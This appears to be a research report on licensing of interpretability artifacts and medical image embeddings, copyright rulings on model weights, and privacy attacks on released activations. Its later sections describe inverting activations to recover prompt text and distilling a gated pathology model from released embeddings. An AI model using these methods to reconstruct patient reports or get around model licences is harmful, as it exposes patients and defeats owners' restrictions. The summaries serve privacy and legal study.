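Harvard Medical School's *ReXGradient-160K* contains 273,004 chest X-rays, with reports, from 109,487 patients at 79 US medical sites. Gradient Health supplied the data, and Harvard shares it with anyone who gives contact details and accepts a licence dated April 2025. The licence permits only non-commercial research. Users may not pass the data on, use it in diagnosis or treatment, or try to identify patients. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the user must then destroy the data.

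All these duties concern "the Data", which Harvard defines as the data available from the repository. The licence does not mention trained models, activations or any other derived material, and Harvard's page has no equivalent of PhysioNet's guidelines on sharing derived models. A transcoder's weights are not, in the ordinary sense of the word, data from the repository, so SAIL Lab can probably share the transcoders, and keep them if Harvard ends the agreement.

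It probably could not sell them, because training a product for sale is a commercial use of the data whatever the product's status. A company that downloads the finished transcoders is in a different position because it has never used the data or accepted Harvard's licence.

The argument would be weaker for a file of activations computed from the reports. The licence forbids users to disclose the data "directly or indirectly", and publishing the file might be an indirect disclosure if someone could reconstruct the reports from the activations.

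### Testing the artifacts against Google's definition

Google calls its collection of health models Health AI Developer Foundations, or HAI-DEF. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), a model derivative is any of the following:

- a modification to the models
- a work "based on" the models
- any other machine learning model that someone creates by transferring patterns of the models' "weights, parameters, operations, or Output" to it, so that it performs similarly

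As an example of the last kind, Google mentions distillation (training one model to imitate another) from "intermediate data representations", a phrase that describes activations well. Google's definition of a derivative excludes outputs.

A transcoder leaves MedGemma's weights unchanged, so it is not a modification. But a researcher who replaces the MLP with the transcoder does modify the model, and the combined model would be a derivative.

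It is less clear whether a transcoder is an imitation of the kind Google describes. A transcoder is a machine learning model, and SAIL Lab trained it on intermediate representations to reproduce what part of MedGemma does. But the definition requires the new model "to perform similarly to HAI-DEF", and a transcoder on its own cannot read an X-ray or answer a question. Google could reply that it defines HAI-DEF as including "trained model weights, and parameters", so imitating one block of weights is enough. Elsewhere in the terms, however, Google writes "any portion or element" when it wants to include parts, and it does not use those words here.

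The definition also depends on purpose, since the transfer must happen "in order to" make the new model perform similarly. Sadanandan and Behzadan wanted to understand MedGemma, not replace it, but they needed similar performance to do so, and their training objective rewards it. On balance, Google has the better argument about purpose but the weaker one about performance.

If a court read the phrase "works based on" the models broadly, it could find that the transcoders are model derivatives, because nobody could have trained them without MedGemma. Two arguments favour a narrower reading. The phrase resembles the US Copyright Act's definition of a derivative work, and under that law a derivative has to include some of the original's protected expression. Also, if every model made with MedGemma's help were a work based on it, the last part of Google's definition, which covers models that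 perform similarly, would be redundant.

The argument for falling outside the definition is stronger for a sparse autoencoder than for a transcoder, because even a perfect autoencoder would only return the activation it received, which MedGemma does not do.

Whether a probe counts as a model derivative may depend on who supplied its labels. A probe for pleural effusion fitted to radiologists' diagnoses learns from the radiologists what to detect. If the researcher instead asks MedGemma whether each patient has an effusion and fits the probe to its answers, this is distillation, because it trains a small model to reproduce MedGemma's answers, even though that model has only 2,561 parameters.

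Activations are the hardest to classify. Google defines an output as "information content output" that results from operating or using a model. A report that MedGemma drafts clearly qualifies. An activation also results from running the model, but the software normally uses it only to compute an answer and doesn't show it to anyone. Google's definition of a derivative mentions intermediate representations and outputs separately, which suggests that they are different. But if a model only computes embeddings, the embedding is the final product and should count as an output.

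Google does not mention transcoders, sparse autoencoders, probes or feature labels in the terms. Every entry in this table is therefore an interpretation of the wording and not Google's stated position.

| Artifact | Modification? | Work based on the model? | Imitation that performs similarly? | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Only if installed in the model | Arguable | Arguable | Uncertain. Safest to treat it as a derivative. |
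| Sparse autoencoder | Only if installed in the model | Arguable | Unlikely | Probably not a derivative |
| Linear probe | No | Unlikely | Unlikely with doctors' labels, likely with MedGemma's answers | Depends on the labels |
| Feature label | No | Unlikely | No, because text is not a model | Not a derivative. If MedGemma wrote it, an output. |
| File of activations | No | Arguable, unless it is an output | No, because data is not a model | Uncertain |

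### What Google requires for a derivative

If the transcoders are derivatives, SAIL Lab must give every recipient a copy of Google's health terms, rather than only mention them on a card, and include a text file called "Notice" with a sentence that Google supplies. It must also tell recipients about Google's use restrictions and write them into its own licence as an enforceable provision (a flow-down clause). Google counts any sharing with a third party as distribution, so these duties would apply even to a researcher who emailed a probe to a colleague at another university.

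The MIT licence alone would not be enough, because it lets recipients use the files for anything. Google lets people add their own terms to a derivative if these do not conflict with the health terms. SAIL Lab could therefore attach Google's restrictions and release the transcoders for non-commercial research only, which would also suit Harvard's licence. Google does not ban commercial use, nor does it ban clinical use by people who have whatever approval health regulators require. SAIL Lab is stricter and states on the transcoders' card that they are not for any clinical use.

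Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) contains the restrictions that recipients would inherit. Many, such as the bans on spam and malware, have little to do with a transcoder, but others could affect auditors. For example, the policy prohibits inferring sensitive information about individuals without the consents and authorizations that the law requires. A researcher might break this rule with a probe that predicts patients' ethnicity, even if the purpose is to check a model for bias.

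Users also may not "intentionally drive" a model or a derivative to break the policy. An auditor who steered MedGemma into encouraging self-harm, to show that it was possible, would breach that rule as written. The policy's only exception for scientific work covers sexually explicit content.

The policy would be hard to pass on as an enforceable rule. For example, Google prohibits automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in healthcare, but lists this under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". It is unclear whether an automated triage tool that misleads nobody is allowed. Google can also update the policy at any time, so a copy of the restrictions that SAIL Lab attached in 2026 could soon be out of date.

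Deletion may be the most serious consequence. Google can end the agreement if a user breaks any term, or if a health regulator seems likely to treat Google as the manufacturer of the user's product. The user must then delete every copy of the models and derivatives in their "possession or control" and stop sharing them. If Google ended SAIL Lab's agreement, the lab would have to take the transcoders down, and other researchers could no longer download them to check published findings. People who already had copies would not have to delete them merely because SAIL Lab's agreement ended.

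Outputs are exempt from deletion, so a researcher with a file of MedGemma activations could keep it if activations count as outputs, but might have to delete it if they count as works based on the model.

### How other licences define a derivative

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover most of its general-purpose Gemma models, define a derivative in nearly the same way. They have the same three kinds of derivative, the same exclusion of outputs, and the same rules on passing on restrictions and deleting copies, but not the conditions about health regulators. The uncertainty about SAIL Lab's transcoders therefore also applies to those that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on Gemma 3 and released under the MIT licence. If these transcoders are derivatives, the MIT licence does not pass on the restrictions that Google requires.

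Google switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, for Gemma 4, as it announced in *Gemma 4* (2026). The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, also lists an Apache licence. Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use a model for and has no rule about imitations. It defines a derivative roughly as copyright law does and excludes works that "remain separable" from the original, which fairly describes a transcoder in its own file. Even someone who shares a clear derivative, such as a fine-tuned model, mainly has to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. A laboratory could use Gemma 4 to study transcoders without these legal doubts, but it would learn nothing about how Google's medical training changed MedGemma.

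The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-ResponsibleAI License 2.0* (2025), one of its ModelGo family of licences for AI models, covers models developed by transferring patterns of "weights, parameters, activations and/or Output" in order to "replicate, approximate, or otherwise achieve" similar behaviour. This wording fits a transcoder better than Google's does, because it includes activations and approximation, which is what a transcoder does. But the behaviour must still be similar to that of "the Model", so a developer who wanted to cover an imitation of a single layer would do better to refer to parts of the model as well as the whole.

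NUS also defines outputs more broadly, as any information or data "generated through operation of the Model", which very probably includes activations. People who share the model or a derivative must attach a copy of the licence, but people who share only outputs need not. The licence's use restrictions still apply to outputs. For example, anyone who uses the model to generate information and then makes it public must state clearly that a machine generated it, which would probably apply to a published file of activations.

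| | Google's health terms and Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | ModelGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating models | Derivatives if made to perform similarly | Not mentioned | Derivatives if made to behave similarly |
| Activations | Named only as material for distillation | Not mentioned | Named as material for imitation, and probably outputs |
| Restrictions on use | Recipients must be bound by them | None | Included in the licence copy that recipients get |
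| Deletion when the agreement ends | Required | Not required | Not mentioned |

### People who download only the transcoder

Google treats anyone who uses, copies or shares any part of its health models or their derivatives as having accepted its terms. If a transcoder is a derivative, anyone who downloads it would, under this rule, have a contract with Google.

US courts are generally reluctant to hold people to terms they had no reasonable chance to notice. Readers of SAIL Lab's card learn that Google's health terms govern MedGemma, but not that using the transcoders means accepting those terms, and people who download the files through a script may never see the card. Google's position would be much stronger if SAIL Lab included the terms and the notice file. The flow-down clause therefore depends on the first publisher to pass on the terms. If the publisher leaves them out, Google has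 a claim against the publisher but a doubtful one against anyone else.

Most serious users will have accepted Google's terms anyway, because using MedGemma counts as acceptance and SAIL Lab's sample code loads MedGemma and computes activations with it before running the transcoder. People who study only the transcoder's weights, for example by comparing its features with those of another dictionary, are the most likely to be free of the contract.

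Google would need a right that applies to everyone, most obviously copyright, to restrict someone who has not agreed to its terms. NUS explicitly relies on such rights in its licence, which grants permission under copyright, patent and database rights. If no such right covers a file, someone who has not agreed to any terms does not need permission to use it.

A copyright claim by Google would face two obstacles. Copyright may not protect model weights at all, because a training algorithm sets them and they may lack a human author, as GPT-4o's feature labels do. Even if weights are protected, Google would have to show that the transcoder contains a copy of all or a substantial part of them. SAIL Lab trained the transcoders on an MLP's inputs and outputs, not on its weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that resemble a model's neurons, but resemblance between independently trained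 weights is weak evidence of copying. Copyright also does not protect what a program does, so closely imitating an MLP's behaviour is not enough to infringe.

### Whether weights can hold copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered the related question of whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Their answers matter for interpretability artifacts because a dictionary or a file of activations could contain a copy of a radiology report or, in principle, of the original model's weights.

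In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, without searching the web, when GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions such as what the chorus of a song was. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) decided mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*.

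According to the editors' headnotes to the judgment, a memorized text counts as a copy because it is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. It was enough for the court that the text was spread over the model's parameters, so GEMA did not have to find a separate record of each song. Germany's text and data mining exception did not help OpenAI because it covers copying to prepare training data but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

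German legal scholars disagree about the ruling. In lecture slides, Förster (2026) cites one who finds it convincing at its core and another, Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), which expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The same Munich court has since ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Suno judgment was not final and the OpenAI appeal was still open on 31 July, when the German music site laut.de reported the ruling in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model's memorization of a song to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly.

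In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, so its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge rejected this claim, writing that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, as quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. Under the resulting rule, as Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarizes it, using infringing copies to make something does not turn the result into an infringing copy.

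The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the Munich and London rulings. They do conflict on principle, but the facts also differed. GEMA showed that simple questions retrieved the lyrics, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights stored none of Getty's pictures.

Neither ruling helps Google much against someone who has only the transcoder. Under the London court's reasoning, a transcoder is another product of learned patterns, not a copy. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google would have to show that someone can recover MedGemma's weights from the transcoder, and nothing in SAIL Lab's results suggests that this is possible.

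The Munich reasoning is more of a problem for activations. If someone can reconstruct a radiology report from a file of activations, the file fits the court's description of a text that is physically fixed and indirectly perceptible, even if no person can read the numbers. A German court that followed this approach might treat publishing the file as publishing the report. Massachusetts law governs Harvard's licence, so a court there would not have to follow Munich, but Harvard could use the reasoning to support an argument that the activations contain "the Data".

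Someone would first have to show that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder had memorized training data. SAIL Lab's eleven passes over the reports could make memorization more likely, but neither transcoder can produce text without MedGemma. If a test did recover a report, the tester would also have to rule out that MedGemma had memorized that report.

The London ruling could also change. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal, explaining in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published the week of the 2026 hearing, describes Getty as asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all.

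The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the High Court accepted that downloading model weights in the UK amounts to importing them. If the Court of Appeal decides that weights can be infringing copies, a British laboratory that downloads a dictionary from an American website could be importing an infringing copy. It would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the file was infringing.

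The copyright holders of the reports, most likely the radiologists or their employers, could bring such a claim. The patients did not write the reports, so they could not use copyright to object to a file that contains their medical details.

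## Three collections of image embeddings released under three sets of terms

Uncertainty over whether activations are patient data, model derivatives or mere outputs matters most for embeddings, because developers already publish them in bulk. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) is Google's release of an embedding for each X-ray in MIMIC-CXR. In *Dataset Card for UNI2-h Pretrained Features*, Harvard's Mahmood Lab describes embeddings of cancer slides (digital scans of thin tissue slices) that it computed with its own model, UNI2-h. *Precomputed Embeddings for Imaging Data Commons (IDC) Pathology Imaging* (Philbrick, 2026) announced a third collection, which Google made from cancer slides with its Path Foundation model.

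The publishers each ran medical images through a model and saved the results so that others would not have to repeat the work, but they released the embeddings under terms that have little in common.

| | MIMIC embeddings | UNI2-h features | Path Foundation embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | Restricted | Public | Public |
| Size of one embedding | 4,096 numbers per X-ray | 1,536 numbers per patch of a slide | 384 numbers per patch of a slide |
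| Who can get them | People with PhysioNet approval who sign its agreement | People with an institutional email address whom the lab approves | Anyone |
| Commercial use | No | Only with the lab's approval | Yes, with credit |
| Passing on copies | No | No | Yes, with credit |

### Terms that follow the data

Google computed the MIMIC embeddings with the first version of CXR Foundation, a model it had trained on 821,544 chest X-rays from India and the United States to tell normal images from abnormal ones. X-rays with similar abnormalities therefore get similar embeddings. MIMIC-CXR has more than 370,000 images, so at four bytes per number the embeddings take about 6 gigabytes. Researchers can train classifiers on them without specialized hardware.

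Each embedding has its own file, named after the original X-ray's identifier. Researchers can use that identifier to match the embedding to the rest of the MIMIC database, including the radiologist's report. People without PhysioNet access have no records to match it to, and releasing the embeddings under the same terms as the images maintains that restriction.

PhysioNet wrote those terms, and Google accepted them by publishing there. Recipients sign the same data use agreement for the embeddings as for the images. Anyone who shares a dataset derived from MIMIC is asked to use the same arrangement.

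Google Health's *CXR Foundation* (2022), the terms for the online service that computed embeddings, barred people from using the service "or any embeddings you generate from the Tool" in patient care. Sellergren and colleagues do not attach this rule to the MIMIC collection, where it would have added little because PhysioNet allows only scientific research.

PhysioNet does not apply these terms to every file it hosts. It also hosts saved weights of Google models for X-rays and pathology slides, which are covered by Google's own research-only terms, set out in *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints*. Google's *CXR Foundation* page lists 243,324 MIMIC-CXR images among the training data for the newer version of that model, but Google distributes the weights under its health terms, which permit commercial use. The model therefore does not carry the PhysioNet restrictions that apply to embeddings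 of MIMIC X-rays. Google's page does not explain the difference, and Google may have an arrangement with PhysioNet.

A recipient can train and test classifiers on MIMIC patients without the model. Sellergren and colleagues give the example of a small network that detects airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. Such classifiers can need very few labeled images. *Health AI Developer Foundations*, a 2024 paper by Kiraly, Baur and colleagues at Google, reports that tuberculosis detectors trained on the original model's embeddings of 45 X-rays did no worse than radiologists on a separate dataset, within the study's allowed margin.

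Using a classifier on a new patient, however, requires running the same version of the model on that patient's X-ray. The newer CXR Foundation produces either 32 lists of 768 numbers or 32 lists of 128. The shorter lists total 4,096 numbers, the same number a classifier from 2023 takes as input, so the classifier could accept them without an error message and return meaningless scores. In 2024 Google was keeping the original model for "legacy support", and it now lists all of CXR Foundation among its legacy models. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared the newer version with a Microsoft model using freshly computed embeddings of the MIMIC images.

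Terms that embeddings inherit from their source data also change when the law on that data changes. In July 2025, PhysioNet began blocking access to certain datasets for people in, or affiliated with, six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, to comply with a US rule on bulk sensitive personal data (PhysioNet, *2025 News*, 2025). The notice does not list the datasets, but if the embeddings are among them, a laboratory in Beijing can no longer check results that depend on the embeddings.

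### Terms that follow the model

UNI2-h has 681 million parameters. Mahmood Lab trained it on more than 200 million small images cut from slides at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and released it in January 2025 with embeddings of more than 25,000 other slides, according to a copy of the project's news on Ecosyste.ms. The lab calls these embeddings "features", but they are different from the features in a dictionary.

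The slides come from three public sources. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC) are US cancer research programmes, and PANDA was a competition to grade prostate cancer. Each slide has a file containing the embeddings and coordinates of its patches, which are 256 pixels square.

Recipients may use the features only for non-commercial academic research, and they agree not to "distribute, publish or reproduce a copy of the features". Colleagues in the same organization must register separately. These conditions repeat those for the model almost word for word.

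But anyone can download the TCGA and CPTAC slides without registration from the *Imaging Data Commons*, a repository funded by the US National Cancer Institute. More than 95% of the repository's data has a Creative Commons (CC BY) licence, which allows commercial use. A company that cannot get the embedding of a TCGA slide can download the slide itself and sell products based on it, so restricting the embedding gives the patient almost no extra privacy.

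The lab's wording also points to the model. Mahmood Lab's *Model Card for UNI* forbids attempts to re-identify the Mass General Brigham patient data used to develop the model. The terms for the features do not ban re-identifying anyone, including the TCGA patients whose slides the lab processed.

PANDA is a partial exception because the PANDA challenge already excludes commercial use of its slides. The slides' licence permits copying and requires anyone who shares an adaptation to use the same licence, but Mahmood Lab released the features under a different one. This mismatch matters only if an embedding is legally an adaptation of the slide, and the Munich and London rulings on model weights suggest that courts could disagree about that.

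The features' licence also conflicts with their access terms. The licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, lets people share exact copies for non-commercial purposes, but the access terms forbid this. Anyone who accepted both should assume the stricter rule applies, though a person who received a copy labeled only with the licence could reasonably rely on its permission.

Mahmood Lab may not have designed the terms with imitation or privacy in mind. It attaches nearly the same text to *TCGA UniformTumor 8K*, a collection of annotated images cut from public TCGA slides. That text still refers to "downloading the features", which suggests someone copied it from an embedding release. The terms therefore depend on who publishes the collection, and they protect the model because the publisher owns it.

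### Terms that follow neither

Google's Path Foundation collection covers almost all of the roughly 68,000 slides that were in the Imaging Data Commons in March 2025. The software found the tissue on each slide, cut it into patches 224 pixels square and computed an embedding of 384 numbers for each patch. Some slides have a few hundred embeddings and others have well over 100,000.

To make the collection searchable, Google grouped the embeddings of each large slide into 500 clusters and kept the average of each cluster. The search index contains 32,465,939 embeddings, or about 477 per slide, so most of them must be averages. On a slide with 100,000 patches, each average represents about 200 patches. Google also released the embedding of every patch, so any detail about individual patients that averaging might have hidden is still available.

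Both the index and the full files are under the CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone may use, alter or sell them if they credit the source. Philbrick's sample code downloads them anonymously. Google includes the archive's identifiers for each slide, the coordinates of each patch and a thumbnail of the slide, so a recipient can trace an embedding to the tissue it came from.

Most of the source images also have this licence, but Google did not carry over each image's terms individually. A small part of the Imaging Data Commons is licensed for non-commercial use only, and Philbrick does not say whether the collection includes embeddings of such slides. NCI tags every file with its licence, so a cautious company could use Google's identifiers to look up each slide and leave out the non-commercial ones.

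The model's terms do not apply to the embeddings either. People who download Path Foundation's weights must accept Google's health terms and pass on the restrictions when they share a derivative. Releasing the embeddings without those restrictions fits the health terms, under which outputs are not derivatives and Google "will not claim ownership over any original Outputs" that users generate. Under Google's terms, a hospital that ran Path Foundation on its own slides could probably publish the embeddings just as freely. The release is only weak evidence for this reading, because Google owns the model and could have chosen any terms.

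Recipients can search the archive without running the model. For each embedding of a chosen slide, Philbrick's sample query finds the 20 most similar embeddings from other patients' slides or other studies in the index, then adds up the similarities for each matching slide. A slide with three matches at a similarity of 0.80 would total 2.40 and rank above a slide with a single match at 0.99. Ranking by the best single match would reverse the order, which might suit a pathologist looking for one small, distinctive area.

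Embedding a slide from outside the archive requires the model, but the computing is cheap. At the prices Kiraly and colleagues gave in 2024, a dollar paid for up to about 317,000 embeddings, so a slide with 100,000 patches would cost roughly 32 cents.

The open collection has a weakness as a test set. Google trained Path Foundation on TCGA slides, and the Imaging Data Commons includes TCGA. A classifier tested on these embeddings may perform better than it would on slides from a new hospital, because Path Foundation's training data included the test images, though not their diagnoses. For this reason, Mahmood Lab kept TCGA, CPTAC and PANDA out of the training data for the first UNI model, and it trained UNI2-h on hospital slides. The restricted collection is probably better for measuring how well a method works on unfamiliar slides.

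### How restricting embeddings can protect a model

Mahmood Lab does not explain why it restricts the features. One plausible reason is that embeddings make it easier to imitate the model that produced them.

Suppose a company wants UNI2-h but does not qualify for access. If the features were open, it could download them along with the public slides and use the coordinates to cut out the same patches. It would then have many pairs, each consisting of a patch $x_i$ and the embedding $e_i$ that UNI2-h computed for it. The company could train a network of its own, $g$, to make this total as small as possible:

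$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - e_i \rVert^2$$

SAIL Lab's transcoders were trained to minimize a similar error, but they imitate only one block of a model, while the new network would imitate the whole encoder. If it did so closely, it could process new slides in place of UNI2-h, and classifiers built for UNI2-h features should work with it too. The company would have built this replacement without needing the hospital's 350,000 slides.

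As with the transcoders, copyright might not help the model's owner, and a contract would bind only people who agreed to it. Mahmood Lab therefore needs to require people to agree to its terms before they can access the embeddings, as well as the model. The model's terms target imitation by prohibiting commercial use of "models trained on outputs from the UNI 2 model" without approval. Paige's terms for Virchow2 include the same clause.

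Restricting access to the features adds only a little protection beyond restricting access to the model. Anyone approved to use UNI2-h can compute unlimited image-feature pairs from any slides, so the features matter mainly to people without approval, who could use them to get around the restriction on the model. An imitation trained on public slides would also probably do worse on tissues and stains that are rare in those slides.

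Google would lose much less from an imitation of Path Foundation, because anyone who accepts the health terms can already download the model's weights. The Path Foundation collection supplies everything needed for an imitation, and there is no ban on making one.

The risk is greater for models that outsiders can reach only through an online service. Kiraly and colleagues explain that some datasets have terms that prohibit releasing models trained on them, and that a service that returns only embeddings can respect those terms. If users collected enough of these embeddings to train a close imitation of the model, they would have much of what the data's owner meant to withhold.

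### The UNI2-h features that someone else computed

A post on Hugging Face announces an independent set of UNI2-h features for TCGA slides, which its creator made because Mahmood Lab's official collection is incomplete.

The post links to a discussion of the gaps, *Clarification on Patch Filtering and Tissue Masking*, in which imuhdawood reported that the official features for some breast cancer slides left out areas of usable tissue. imuhdawood gave three slides as examples and asked how the lab had chosen the patches. Another user guessed that the lab had taken a sample. A mirrored copy of the thread shows no answer from the lab.

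The new set includes every patch in which the software detected tissue. Researchers can download it one slide at a time, and pictures show which areas it covers.

The post does not mention a licence or conditions of access, so anyone who wants to use the features has to look for terms on the dataset's own page. The omission does not imply permission for commercial use.

Mahmood Lab's terms do not clearly forbid a release like this. They prohibit passing on copies of the model or the lab's own features, and newly computed embeddings are neither. As in Paige's terms for Virchow2, the wording about datasets created from the model restricts only commercial use. The lab would find it hard to argue that embeddings, which describe tissue, are an altered version of its model, and it may not object to the release anyway.

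Others who publish such embeddings have copied the model's licence. Lab-Rasool's *TCGA* collection, for example, includes embeddings from the first UNI model and is labelled CC BY-NC-ND 4.0. Recipients can see from the label that they may not sell the files, but it omits Mahmood Lab's other terms, such as the rule that models trained on UNI's outputs count as derivatives.

### What the restrictions cost other researchers

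A researcher who builds a survival model on the official UNI2-h features can publish the code and the results, but not the features. Readers who want to check the work have to apply to Mahmood Lab for access. yuukilp's *UNI2-h-DSS* provides the patients' follow-up times and survival data and links to the features elsewhere. This works as long as the linked features stay available and unchanged and the reader qualifies for access. A company engineer, or a patient group without an institutional email address, may not qualify.

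The missing tissue makes checking harder. If a second team computes its own features and gets a different result, the cause could be the patches, the software or a mistake in the original study. The simplest way to find out would be to publish both sets of features side by side, but the lab's terms forbid publishing its set. Approved users can at least use the coordinates to see which patches the lab included, and those who also have the model can recompute the features for the same patches.

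Some researchers release the embeddings behind their studies. The gated *PathSeek-MAS* collection includes UNI embeddings for 503 ovarian cancer slides, so that approved readers can start from the same embeddings the study used.

PhysioNet also forbids researchers to pass on copies, but a researcher who has corrected or extended the MIMIC embeddings can submit the new files to PhysioNet, where other approved users can get them. This is slower than an open download, but readers end up with the exact files. Mahmood Lab's terms describe no such route for sharing an improved version of its features.

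Researchers using the Path Foundation collection can post the files used in a study, including any corrections. However, the licence cannot make up for what embeddings leave out. *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, a summary published by the Radiological Society of North America, notes that researchers who had only a chest X-ray model's embeddings could not retrain the model to reduce its bias.

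## What attackers can recover from released activations

Researchers' attacks on activations have ranged from completely successful to almost entirely unsuccessful, depending on the model, the type of data and what the attacker already had. The attacks test whether embeddings reveal less about a patient than the scans or reports they replace, as people who publish them often assume.

Some of the attacks have goals other than inversion. Linkage matches records that belong to the same person, such as an embedding from one hospital and a scan from another. Re-identification also identifies the person. Attribute inference predicts information the publisher left out, such as the patient's sex.

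An attack achieves little if the attacker could get the original data on the same terms as the activations, as is the case for the three collections of image embeddings. The experiments matter more for a hospital or laboratory that wants to share activations more widely than the data they came from.

### Recovering text from the activation of every token

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost surely holds for decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right:

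$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are two prompts, $\theta$ is the trained model's weights and $r$ is the activation of a prompt's last token. If the prompts differ by even one word, their activations differ too.

Nikolaou and colleagues showed that two different prompts can share an activation only if the model's weights have certain exact values. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of hitting those values, and ordinary training does not lead to them. They also compared the activations of about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two alike. Many researchers had previously assumed that models lose part of the prompt, because single steps do discard information. Normalization, for example, turns a list of numbers and the same list doubled into almost the same result.

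The proof alone does not help an attacker, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activation of every token at one layer. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. If the text is "small pleural effusion", the first activation depends only on "small", and running the model on one candidate word after another will eventually reproduce it. The same search then finds "pleural", and then "effusion". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT needs at most about a million checks to find the right one.

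SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of the smallest version of GPT-2, taking an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every ten-token prompt the researchers tried on compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In principle, the last token's activation is enough to recover a prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for doing this to future work.

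*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a more gradual search, which adjusts an artificial token in small steps until its activation matches the target and only then chooses the nearest real token. On ten-token web texts run through the same small GPT-2, the search recovered 66.9% exactly with moderate settings and 97.5% when it was longer and wider. In a comparison on 100 texts, its best setting recovered 96%, while SIPIT recovered all of them and was about 47 times as fast.

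Słowikowski and Majewski's method lets an attacker check whether a recovery is correct. After a correct recovery, the model reproduces the saved activations almost perfectly, and after a mistake the mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger. The mistakes were mostly in common words such as "the" and "and", and rarely in names, technical terms and digits, which are the sensitive parts of a medical report. However, they counted mistakes without dividing by how often each word occurred, so common words would probably have topped the list anyway.

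A file of MAIRA-2 activations would be harder to invert than these prompts. Every activation after an X-ray depends on the image as well as the words, and Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last token of each image. Without the X-ray, an attacker could not simply test one word after another. Nikolaou and colleagues leave models that process images as an open problem. The activations that SAIL Lab computed from about 145,000 radiology reports are closer to the experimental conditions, because the lab gave MedGemma only text. The lab released the transcoders it trained on those activations, but not the activations.

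### What a gate on the weights prevents

Both methods require the model's weights, because the attacker has to run the model on guesses. Anyone can get MAIRA-2's weights by accepting terms on a web page. This gives Microsoft a record of who accepted and a claim for breach of contract, but is unlikely to stop someone prepared to reconstruct patients' reports.

Individual approval is harder to get around, but it also has limits. Most researchers who want activations for interpretability work also need the model, so they already have what SIPIT requires. Approved users can also leak the weights, and the developer cannot recall leaked weights. If a laboratory posts activations openly and relies on restricted access to the model, the patients' privacy depends on every approved user of that model, including people who have never signed a data use agreement.

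Keeping the weights on the developer's own computers would prevent both attacks, but not every attack. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reconstructed short texts from embeddings that OpenAI and Mistral sell online, without access to either company's model weights. They collected embeddings for about 8.8 million web passages and trained one network to guess a text from its embedding. A second network improved each guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the target. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training both networks took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

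Elaasar and Lopes tested the attack on 800 health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% exactly from OpenAI's embeddings, 31.6% from Mistral's and 14.8% from those of an older open model, GTR-base. They recovered 24.5% of instructions on general subjects and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages from OpenAI's embeddings.

The health-related instructions were user prompts that contained words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not clinical notes. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that repeated patterns such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have made the prompts easier to guess. They did not run a control with shuffled embeddings, which would have shown how much the networks could predict without the correct embedding. Radiology reports also contain many stock phrases, but they are usually much longer than 80 characters, and a single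 embedding has a fixed size however long the text is.

The original version of this attack, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting, so the 47.4% is not an upper limit either.

| Study | What the attacker has | Text | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights, and the activation of every token | 20-token prompts | 100% |
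| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights, and the activation of every token | 10-token web texts | 66.9% to 97.5%, depending on the search |
| Elaasar and Lopes | One embedding per text, and permission to embed other texts | Health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters | 14.8% to 47.4%, depending on the model |

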